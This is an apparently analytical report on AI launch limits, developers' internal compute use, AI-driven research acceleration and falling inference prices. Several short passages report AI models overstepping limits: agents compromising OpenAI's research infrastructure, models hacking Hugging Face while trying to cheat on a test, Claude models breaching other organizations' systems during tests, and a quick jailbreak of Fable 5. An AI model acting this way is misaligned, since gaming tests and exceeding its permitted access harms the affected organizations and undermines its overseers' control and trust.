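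Customers who already had the plan could keep the old allowance through October 29, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. For a month, therefore, two people paying $200 could have very different limits, depending on whether they subscribed before the pause.

On the day it reopened the plan, OpenAI also introduced a $500 plan with the largest allowance and exclusive access to Ultrafast, a faster version of Astra. OpenAI later said that Ultrafast uses the allowance at eight times the standard rate, so a subscriber who used it for everything could process only an eighth as many tokens before reaching the limit. OpenAI was rationing speed as well as the amount of use.

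OpenAI also began offering "dots", agents that run on Astra and keep working between conversations. For the first month, their work did not count toward the allowances of eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users. OpenAI would have had little reason to offer this if it were still badly short of chips, although it controlled the load by introducing dots gradually.

On October 29, seven weeks after the pause began, OpenAI canceled the planned cut for existing subscribers to the $200 plan and doubled the smaller allowance that new subscribers had been getting. Everyone on the plan then had the old allowance for Work and Codex. OpenAI also doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans but didn't change the allowance on Plus.

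OpenAI did not explain in its release notes why it had reversed the cut. More chips may have made the reversal possible, but models that need less compute probably helped too. OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for everyday work, on October 26. Subscribers who chose these models for routine tasks would have left more capacity for Astra.

### GPT-6.2 in November

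OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. It is unclear whether the company again admitted a small group first or set tighter limits for the first days. In early December, OpenAI listed no five-hour limit for Work and Codex on any of its three Pro plans, so the new models had not led to lasting five-hour limits for its heaviest subscribers, though a short restriction at launch could have ended by then.

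## Ten thousand agents on one problem: use inside the developer

In the first week of September 2026, while OpenAI's subscribers waited for GPT-6 Astra, the company had about 10,000 copies of a stronger model working on one mathematical problem. Message caps, waitlists and sign-up pauses apply to customers, but a developer's own staff can use a model before its release, and the developer decides how many chips to give them.

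### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow starting from rest can break down this way under a smooth outside force.

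On September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that result, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had the proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

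Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirms that the model that found the proof was not available to the public. OpenAI called it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and had been training it only since August 28. Training continued during the run, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. OpenAI was running thousands of copies within days of starting training, whereas estimates of how many copies a developer can run usually start from the day training ends.

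The run doesn't show that a chip shortage was keeping this model from customers. The model was unfinished, and OpenAI would have had to test its safety before releasing it.

### What 880,000 agent-hours amount to

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours. A person working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year works 2,000 hours, so the run equals 440 human working years if an agent-hour counts the same as an hour of a person's work.

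The total is rough, because the group may not have had 10,000 agents from the start. If it reached that size only after the 50-hour result on fluids without viscosity, the main effort was closer to 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 working years. The total can be checked against OpenAI's count of about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes. Spread over 880,000 agent-hours, that is 41 tokens a second for each agent, a plausible speed for one working nearly all the time.

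Tokens also give another way to compare the run with human work, using the rates that Epoch AI applied to GPT-5:

| Method of comparison | Human working years |
|---|---|
| One agent-hour counts as one human hour | 440 |
| Tokens, at human thinking speed | about 2,200 |
| Tokens, at GPT-5's rate on software tasks (low end) | 650 |
| Tokens, at GPT-5's rate on software tasks (high end) | 65 |

These figures do not mean that 440 mathematicians would have found the proof in a year, or that they would have needed that long. Many agents probably repeated one another's work or followed ideas that led nowhere. The comparison also omits the researchers who steered the agents, the computation used to train the model and the decades of mathematics it learned from. Speed matters too, since no employer could hire 10,000 specialists and have their combined result within four days.

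Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's API price. The same method gives $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes share.

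If the computing cost $5 million at $2 per chip-hour, OpenAI used about 28,000 chips for 88 hours, less than 2% of what it had at the end of 2025. Giving those chips to subscribers would not have prevented the pause on the $200 plan, which began two days after OpenAI announced the proof. A developer can lack the chips to serve its customers and still have plenty for a project it cares about.

The project also competed with OpenAI's own customers. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, with extensive help from Claude and Codex. According to Willison, the OpenAI model they mainly used was GPT-5.6 Sol. Buckmaster has asked whether their work influenced OpenAI's. OpenAI says it didn't see their work before publication, but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped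 improve its models.

### How developers divide their chips

In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing power to run experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Serving customers and training the models it released took the rest. By 2025, the split between research and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which counts training as research. It gives these estimates of the computing power that five developers used for all purposes in December 2025:

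| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The share going to customers rose between 2024 and 2025, but the number of chips used for research did not fall. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If the even split still held a year later, research alone had about 870,000, more than twice the company's total a year earlier.

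Agents blur the division, because a researcher who uses one is running inference to do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that this use has grown quickly. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about as much as many programmers earn. The 90th percentile is now above $7,000 a day. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

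Willison noticed that median spending in OpenAI's chart rose from around $150 a day in July to $600 in late August, and guessed that staff had gained access to Astra. If so, they had been using it for more than a month before OpenAI released it to its first customers.

In total, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is about 25 agent-hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. An organization of 3,000 researchers would have about 3,000 agents running on average, far fewer than in the Navier–Stokes group. A shortage of copies therefore probably isn't the main limit on researchers' use of agents. Their own time is more likely to be, since over the preceding six months people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

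### Why the first large effect might come from inside

A shortage of chips delays discoveries much less than it delays effects that depend on millions of people using a new model, such as the automation of office paperwork. A discovery only has to be made once. A proof, a software flaw or a better way to train models can spread through a paper, an attack or the next release, even if only the developer's staff ever used the model that found it.

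AI research is the most important example because its results can be used to improve AI. A developer can give its researchers a new model months before customers get it, and because researchers are few compared with the public, they need relatively few chips. If the model helps them build a better successor sooner, that successor can speed up their work again. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The developer could be using a much stronger model internally by the time the waitlist for the earlier one cleared.

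Experts disagree about whether research will speed up this much. *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two views. Some observers expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration that people may struggle to understand or control. Others see AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

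Epoch AI's 2025 review summarizes a different objection. Two of its contributors, Ege and Matthew, argue that AI will create most of its value by automating many kinds of work across the economy, rather than by speeding up research. They note that research and development arguably contributed only modestly to productivity growth between 1988 and 2020. If they are right, most of AI's effect still depends on customers having enough capacity. But their argument is about total economic value, and a developer could make rapid progress internally before much of that value appeared.

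### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

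METR measured the change with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

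METR's tentative estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.)

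Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The benchmarks also favor tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

Even so, METR's access makes its estimate better evidence than the company's own public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning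 threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold, but it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models.

The assessment supports the first step of the argument, that AI can speed up research inside a developer while customers face limits. It is weaker evidence for the later steps, because staff may not have needed early access to benefit, since well-funded customers could use many of the same models through the API, and because a doubling in one year does not show that the next will come sooner.

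### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on the model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It found that AI was automating some parts of the process but people remained involved. A company can write code several times faster without improving its models several times faster if researchers still have to wait for experiments or for people to decide what to try next.

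On November 29, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and credited it with a faster release schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. AI that helps people design, train and debug its successor counts as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense used in the interview, even if the whole process has not sped up much. Frequent releases don't prove faster progress, because a developer can release smaller improvements more often. The October finding deserves more weight because Google published it in a formal risk assessment, while an executive in an interview has reason to make the company's progress sound impressive.

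DeepMind probably had more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, though the estimates overlap. Anthropic's greater reported acceleration is therefore unlikely to come simply from having more chips. The companies may use AI differently or measure acceleration differently.

### Chips for experiments and chips for customers

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe the relationship. Let P be the rate of progress in AI software, L the amount of research labor from people and AI, and C the computing power available for research. Then:

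P is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45

Doubling labor without adding chips raises the rate of progress by only 46%, and doubling the rate this way would take about 3.5 times as much labor. Doubling both labor and research compute doubles the rate. Adding agents therefore brings diminishing gains unless the supply of chips for experiments grows too.

Tadepalli argues that when researchers become more productive, their developer has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Counting the extra computing power separately lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, and AI may be the reason the extra chips were worth buying. But if Tadepalli is right, scarce chips slow research inside a developer, even though launch limits don't. OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" and expects it may matter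 more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had many more chips by then.

Chips used for research earn no immediate revenue. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to research, that is $25 billion, more than 60% of the $40 billion in annualized revenue that Stewart reports for the company. When customers want more than OpenAI can supply, it also loses sales by keeping chips for research. This limits how much of its fleet a developer can give its own agents for months at a time. It hardly limits short projects. At API prices, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost roughly as much as one hour of OpenAI's compute, which is about $5.7 million at $50 billion a year.

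Safety rules can restrict internal use too. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking ability. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but OpenAI's researchers moved most of that capacity to other models. By OpenAI's figures, total chip use in the training work it analyzed fell by only about 2%.

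## Whether launch limits slow real-world impact

The launch limits described so far lasted from five days to most of a year, and nearly all of them left people another way to get the model or something close to it:

| Case | What the developer restricted | How long | Who was exempt | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | API access | 114 days for existing customers | Early partners, invited developers | Bing, ChatGPT Plus |
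| ChatGPT Plus, November 2023 | New subscriptions | 29 days | Existing subscribers | API, Bing |
| Sora, February 2024 | All public use | 10 months | Testers, artists, some reviewers | Runway, Luma and Kuaishou from summer 2024 |
| o1-preview to o3, September 2024 | Weekly messages on Plus | 11 months | Large API customers | GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 from January 2025 |
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | API top-ups | Nearly 3 weeks | Customers with money in their accounts | R1 on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds |
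| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Access on Plus | 6 days | Pro subscribers, API customers | GPT-4o, o3-mini |
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | Weekly messages on Plus | 5 days at the lowest cap | Pro and Team subscribers | Automatic routing, API |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | 9 weeks | About 50 organizations | Older Claude models, much weaker at hacking |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | All use | 19 days | Nobody | Opus 4.8, other developers' models |
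| Kimi K3, July 2026 | New consumer subscriptions | At least 8 days | Existing subscribers, API customers | Other hosts from July 27 |
| Fable 5 on the $20 plan, July 2026 | Use within the monthly fee | Still in force in December, apart from a free week | API customers, Max subscribers | Usage credits, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | New $200 subscriptions | 19 days | Existing subscribers | API, cheaper plans |

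Safety concerns most likely explain the limit on Mythos Preview, and a government order caused Fable 5's suspension. A shortage of chips at least partly explains most of the other limits. Of the pauses on new purchases, the three with known end dates lasted between about 19 and 29 days.

### The case that limits buy useful time

Some flaws in a new model appear only once many people use it. If a developer admits customers gradually, a flaw that appears in the first week affects fewer of them, and the developer can fix it before admitting the rest. Schools, employers and regulators can also watch what early users do and prepare for wider use.

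Serious flaws can appear quickly, as when someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days. A waitlist might not have prevented this, since a few skilled users can be enough to find such a technique. But with one, fewer people could have copied the technique before Anthropic blocked it.

The best evidence that people can use a few weeks productively comes from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws that 21 major organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, disclosed each month in a public database. Before Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, the monthly record was about 490. The organizations disclosed around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. At the previous record rate, disclosing that many flaws would have taken more than eight months.

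Not all of this increase came from the restricted release. Epoch AI notes that more people may have been looking for flaws, and by July anyone could pay to use Fable 5. Disclosing a flaw also doesn't protect a computer until its owner installs the fix. But the count leaves out flaws that defenders have found but not yet published. Anthropic says participants in Project Glasswing have found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

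A capacity limit would probably have produced less of this benefit. Anthropic gave the model first to organizations that maintain important software, whereas a message cap or a sign-up pause doesn't give anyone a specific task for the extra time. Limits can also keep defenders from using a model. *U.S. chatbot use passes 50 percent* reports that when the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, critics signed an open letter arguing that this made it harder for Americans to secure their code. They added that Chinese models were only months behind.

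### The case that limits stop mostly casual users

Most people are not waiting for the newest model. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, so a launch limit has no direct effect on the other half. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, an average of fewer than four a day each. Someone who sends four messages a day would never have reached GPT-4's spring 2023 cap of 25 messages every three hours.

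Use of the best models is even more concentrated. In April 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. The rest mainly used weaker models or had tight limits on better ones. If each paying user needed 20 times as much computing power as a free user, that 5% would account for just over half of the demand for computing power, so a developer could turn away most of its users and still meet most of that demand.

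The heaviest users can usually pay to avoid a limit. In most of the 2025 and 2026 cases, a company could buy the model through an API while individuals waited or used up their allowances. The 114-day wait for GPT-4's API is an important exception because it affected businesses that wanted to build products and were willing to pay.

People can get around launch limits by stealing access as well as by paying for it. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally of reported attacks, includes several cases of "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into someone else's cloud account and run AI models on it. The victim pays the bill, and the criminals skip the queue. Selling fewer subscriptions does little to stop them.

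People who want a new model start using it quickly. OpenAI's API traffic roughly doubled in the 24 hours after it released GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of new preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some mathematicians may have become more willing to disclose AI use, but a sixfold rise in four months suggests that limits on Mythos and Fable did not slow mathematicians much.

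The general public's use of AI grew rapidly while capacity was tight. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in March and April found that the share using Claude each week rose from 3.0% to 4.3%, even though Anthropic was tightening its peak-hour limits. The true increase could be much smaller or larger because the margins of error are wide. These polls count users, so they don't show whether limits kept people from using a model as much as they wanted.

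This argument is weaker for people who could benefit from a better model but won't pay for it. When OpenAI gave free users automatic access to reasoning in August 2025, many more of them began using it. Someone who uses AI casually may still have an important medical or legal question.

### What outages and bans reveal

The cases above show who could get a model, but not how much less people accomplished without it. Outages and bans help measure that loss because they remove access suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how much work people have to do.

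Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, which let researchers test how access to it affected programmers. They compared changes in the work of 88,022 open-source programmers in Italy, France and Portugal. France and Portugal had no ban, so their programmers show what would probably have happened in Italy without one. They estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4% and knowledge sharing by 9.6%.

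Another analysis of the same ban found no systematic effect on the total output of more experienced programmers and only small losses on some routine tasks. Some Italians could get around the block with a virtual private network, so both analyses may understate what ChatGPT was worth to people who lost it.

Even the larger estimate implies that a short launch limit reduces output only slightly. A programmer shut out for the whole 29-day pause on ChatGPT Plus would lose 6.4% of output, or a little more than one day's work. The loss would usually be smaller, because the programmer could still use the free version. A similar interruption would probably reduce output more today, since agents can now do tasks that take a person a day or more.

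Short outages can matter more when work can't wait. Research summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) found that stock trading volume fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. The drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage. Share prices also moved less, which is consistent with fewer investors trading on new information. An investor who has to wait three hours to analyze an earnings report may miss the chance to trade on it, whereas a programmer can often catch up the next day.

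Estimates based on outages may understate the harm from a long wait for access, because people keep some of what they have learned from AI when it goes down. In a study of customer support workers, those who had used an AI assistant remained more productive during its outages than they had been before using it. People waiting for a new model can't yet learn from it, so a waitlist can delay learning as well as immediate output, although much of what they learned from an older model will carry over.

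None of these studies examined a message cap or compared a new model with its predecessor, so they are most useful as a rough guide to the size of the effect. Losing access to a chatbot altogether in 2023 reduced programmers' measured output by a few percent at most. A temporary cap on one model is therefore unlikely to have slowed the wider economy noticeably.

### Many copies or a few

Whether launch limits slow an effect depends more on how many copies of the model the effect requires than on whether it is good or bad. Replacing a large amount of human labor takes many copies working continuously, while breaking into one company's network may take only a few copies for a short time.

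Suppose a developer can run 100,000 copies of a new model, and that an hour of a copy's work equals an hour of a person's. Because copies can work around the clock, replacing the work of ten million full-time employees would take about 2.4 million of them. An attack might use 20 copies for a week. This table also shows what would happen if the developer could run only 1,000 copies:

| Task | Copies needed | Share possible with 100,000 copies | Share possible with 1,000 copies |
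|---|---|---|---|
| The work of 10 million employees | 2.4 million | 4% | 0.04% |
| One attack | 20 | All of it | All of it |

With 100,000 copies, the developer would need about 24 times as much capacity to replace all ten million employees. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the recent worldwide rate, reaching that level would take about two years. The attacker needs only one five-thousandth of the existing capacity. If each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, an organized criminal group could afford the week's use, which would cost about $24,000 for output at Fable 5.2's API price, plus the cost of input.

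Some harms fall between these extremes. A fraudster who wanted to hold a 5,000-token conversation with each of a million people would need 5 billion tokens, about as many as 1,200 copies of a model can write in a day. A limit on the newest model could slow this fraud, but a cheaper model would probably write convincing messages too. Deceptive images need even less capacity. In tests reported by Epoch AI, US adults recognized AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

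Caps can still stop a small group if the model usually fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If attempts at a dangerous task are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of success, someone limited to 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once and would need about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%. If each attempt has a 6% chance, 50 attempts are enough to reach 95%. The same cap therefore offers much less protection once a model becomes better at the task.

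Incidents inside AI developers confirm that a model can break into real systems without a large public release. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Epoch AI reports that the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. Launch limits could not have prevented any of these incidents, because the developers were running the models themselves.

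### Cyber incidents after Fable 5

Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compares Epoch AI/Ipsos polls from June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of adults affected by cyber incidents since Fable 5's launch. One might expect an increase soon after release if a widely available model made hacking much easier.

This is good evidence against a sudden, very large increase. It can't rule out a smaller one, because Americans already face so much online crime. In a poll reported in *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026), 58% of adults said they received suspected scams every day. In a separate Gallup survey, about one in ten said that in the past year a scammer had tricked someone in their household into losing money or giving access to a financial account.

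Suppose 10% of adults suffer a cyber incident in a given period, and a pollster asks 1,000 people before a model's release and another 1,000 afterwards. The margin of error on the change would be about 2.6 percentage points, so an increase from 10% to 12% could easily go undetected, although it would mean more than 5 million additional victims.

Fable's safeguards may also have stopped some attacks, but their effect is hard to measure from the number of requests they block because some of those requests are harmless. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than before in early tests, while Anthropic said its protection was just as strong. If Anthropic is right, most of the extra requests blocked by the earlier safeguards were legitimate. Attackers could also use models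 with weaker safeguards, although Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity tasks.

Another possibility is that the harm takes longer to appear. The September poll came about three months after Fable's launch, and the model was unavailable for 19 days of that time. Attackers need time to adapt their methods, and people may not learn for months that someone has stolen their data from a company. Victims' reluctance to report scams is a less likely explanation, because these polls ask people directly. Thomson-DeVeaux found that few victims tell the authorities, but that would distort police figures.

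Defenders' use of AI could also have offset attackers' use of it. The rise in disclosed flaws shows that defenders were finding many more that summer. If they fixed the most dangerous ones quickly, the total could have stayed flat even as attack tools improved.

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 27 AI-assisted attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17, which makes the annual rate for 2026 about 2.5 times that of 2025. AI also carried out part of the attack itself more often, in 79 of the 2026 cases compared with 13 in 2025. The tally includes only publicly reported attacks, so greater interest in AI hacking could explain part of the increase.

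24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) reproduces a social media post that credits a "Rand Group" with an estimate that cyber incidents rose from an annual rate of 3,500 to almost 10,000 after the launches of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The post doesn't explain what counts as an incident or how the group made the estimate, so the estimate deserves little weight.

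The polls and the tally can both be right, because a few hundred attacks, many of them on companies, would hardly change the share of all adults who notice an incident. Neither source is much evidence that capacity limits kept the poll results flat, since anyone who could pay Anthropic's API prices had access to Fable 5 from its first day, except during the suspension.

### Launch limits and slower obstacles

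Even people with full access to AI use it for much less than it could do. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* describes an OpenAI study of the 18% of US jobs at highest risk of automation, such as data entry and bookkeeping. AI could in theory handle 90% of the tasks in these jobs, but workers use it for less than a quarter of that. The 90% estimate may be too high, since a task that AI can do in theory can still require constant checking. But launch limits that last a few weeks can't explain such a large gap.

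Part of the delay comes from how organizations work. Employees have to learn which tasks a tool does well, and the larger gains often require a company to redesign its processes and reassign responsibilities. A company may also have to approve a supplier, check its security and negotiate a contract. These steps can easily take longer than OpenAI's 19-day pause in selling its $200 plan.

A launch limit doesn't always add to the delay caused by a company's approval process. If a company needs six months to approve a supplier and can start before it gets access to the model, a one-month waitlist causes no extra delay. If its staff must test the model before the approval process can begin, the same waitlist delays its use of the model by a month. Later models from the same supplier may need little new approval, so access limits could matter more as companies become used to AI.

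Regulation can be much slower or much faster than a capacity limit. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users three days after Fable 5's release. Because Anthropic then disabled the model for everyone, the order restricted access more than any chip shortage in the table.

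Capacity limits are most likely to delay work that needs a lot of output and has a small budget. GPT-4's waitlist kept some small software companies from building products for nearly four months, and its caps made large academic tests difficult. The pause on Astra's $200 plan had a similar but shorter effect on independent programmers who couldn't afford API prices. Limits can also make the wider public wait to find out what a new model can do, as Sora's long preview did for people who wanted to try it themselves.

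Limited capacity could also slow the replacement of human labor, but only if employers wanted more copies than developers could supply. Stewart calls future demand for tens or hundreds of millions of agents an open question. Some replacement is already happening. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a survey of 1,106 employed US adults in which one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. If companies learned to hand over whole jobs within weeks of a release, the supply of chips could slow replacement more than their own procedures would.

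## Whether cheaper inference weakens the limit

The cost of a given level of model ability has fallen steeply since 2023, and developers now have many times more chips. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were still rationing their newest models in 2026. A developer can run more copies of each new model than of the last one and still have too few to meet demand.

Suppose a developer can run a million copies of its best model, and customers want two million. A year later it releases a better model and can run 2.3 million copies of it. Because the new model can do more kinds of work, customers now want six million. The developer meets 38% of demand instead of 50%, so the shortage is worse and it has to ration the model more strictly. But it is running more than twice as many copies, and the number of copies is what limits how much the model can do in the world.

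### Falling and rising prices

The fixed-capability price is the price of reaching a given level of performance. It falls as newer models reach that level more cheaply. The frontier price, which is the price of using the most capable model available, can rise at the same time.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold drop.

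The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. It falls 66% a quarter at first, which would be 75-fold over a year, and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop is lost profit, which doesn't enable the same chips to serve more people.

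Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. They then fitted this equation to the models that offered the best performance for their price:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

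Here s is the model's score, from 0 to 1, and t is the date. The coefficient β₂ is the rate at which cost changes over time for models with the same score. To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, whose hosts can't charge much more than their costs. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware and attributed the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

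Other methods give very different estimates. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the yearly fall at about thirtyfold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analyzed 21,024 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by only about half each year. Part of the difference is probably that Zhu's index covers models across the market, and many buyers don't use the cheapest model that could do the job. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions might have leaked into training data changed the estimated rate of decline by two-thirds.

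Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year as models became larger and reasoned for longer.

### What frontier models have cost

This table holds the amount of use constant. The chat request has 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, and the agent task has a million tokens of input and 50,000 of output, with no discount for cached input:

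| Launch | Model | Price per million input / output tokens | Chat request | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 / $60 | 6 cents | $33.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 / $30 | 2.5 cents | $11.50 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 / $15 | 1.3 cents | $5.75 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $75 / $150 | 15 cents | $82.50 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | 0.6 cents | $1.75 |
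| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | 8.8 cents | $31.25 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | 3.5 cents | $12.50 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 3.5 cents | $12.50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 2.8 cents | $10.00 |

The price per token of frontier models has gone up and down without a steady trend. A chat request to Fable 5.2 costs a little under half what one to GPT-4 cost. How people use the models has changed more than the price. Someone who once sent GPT-4 a 6-cent question and now gives Fable 5.2 a $10 task spends 167 times as much each time, although the price per token has fallen.

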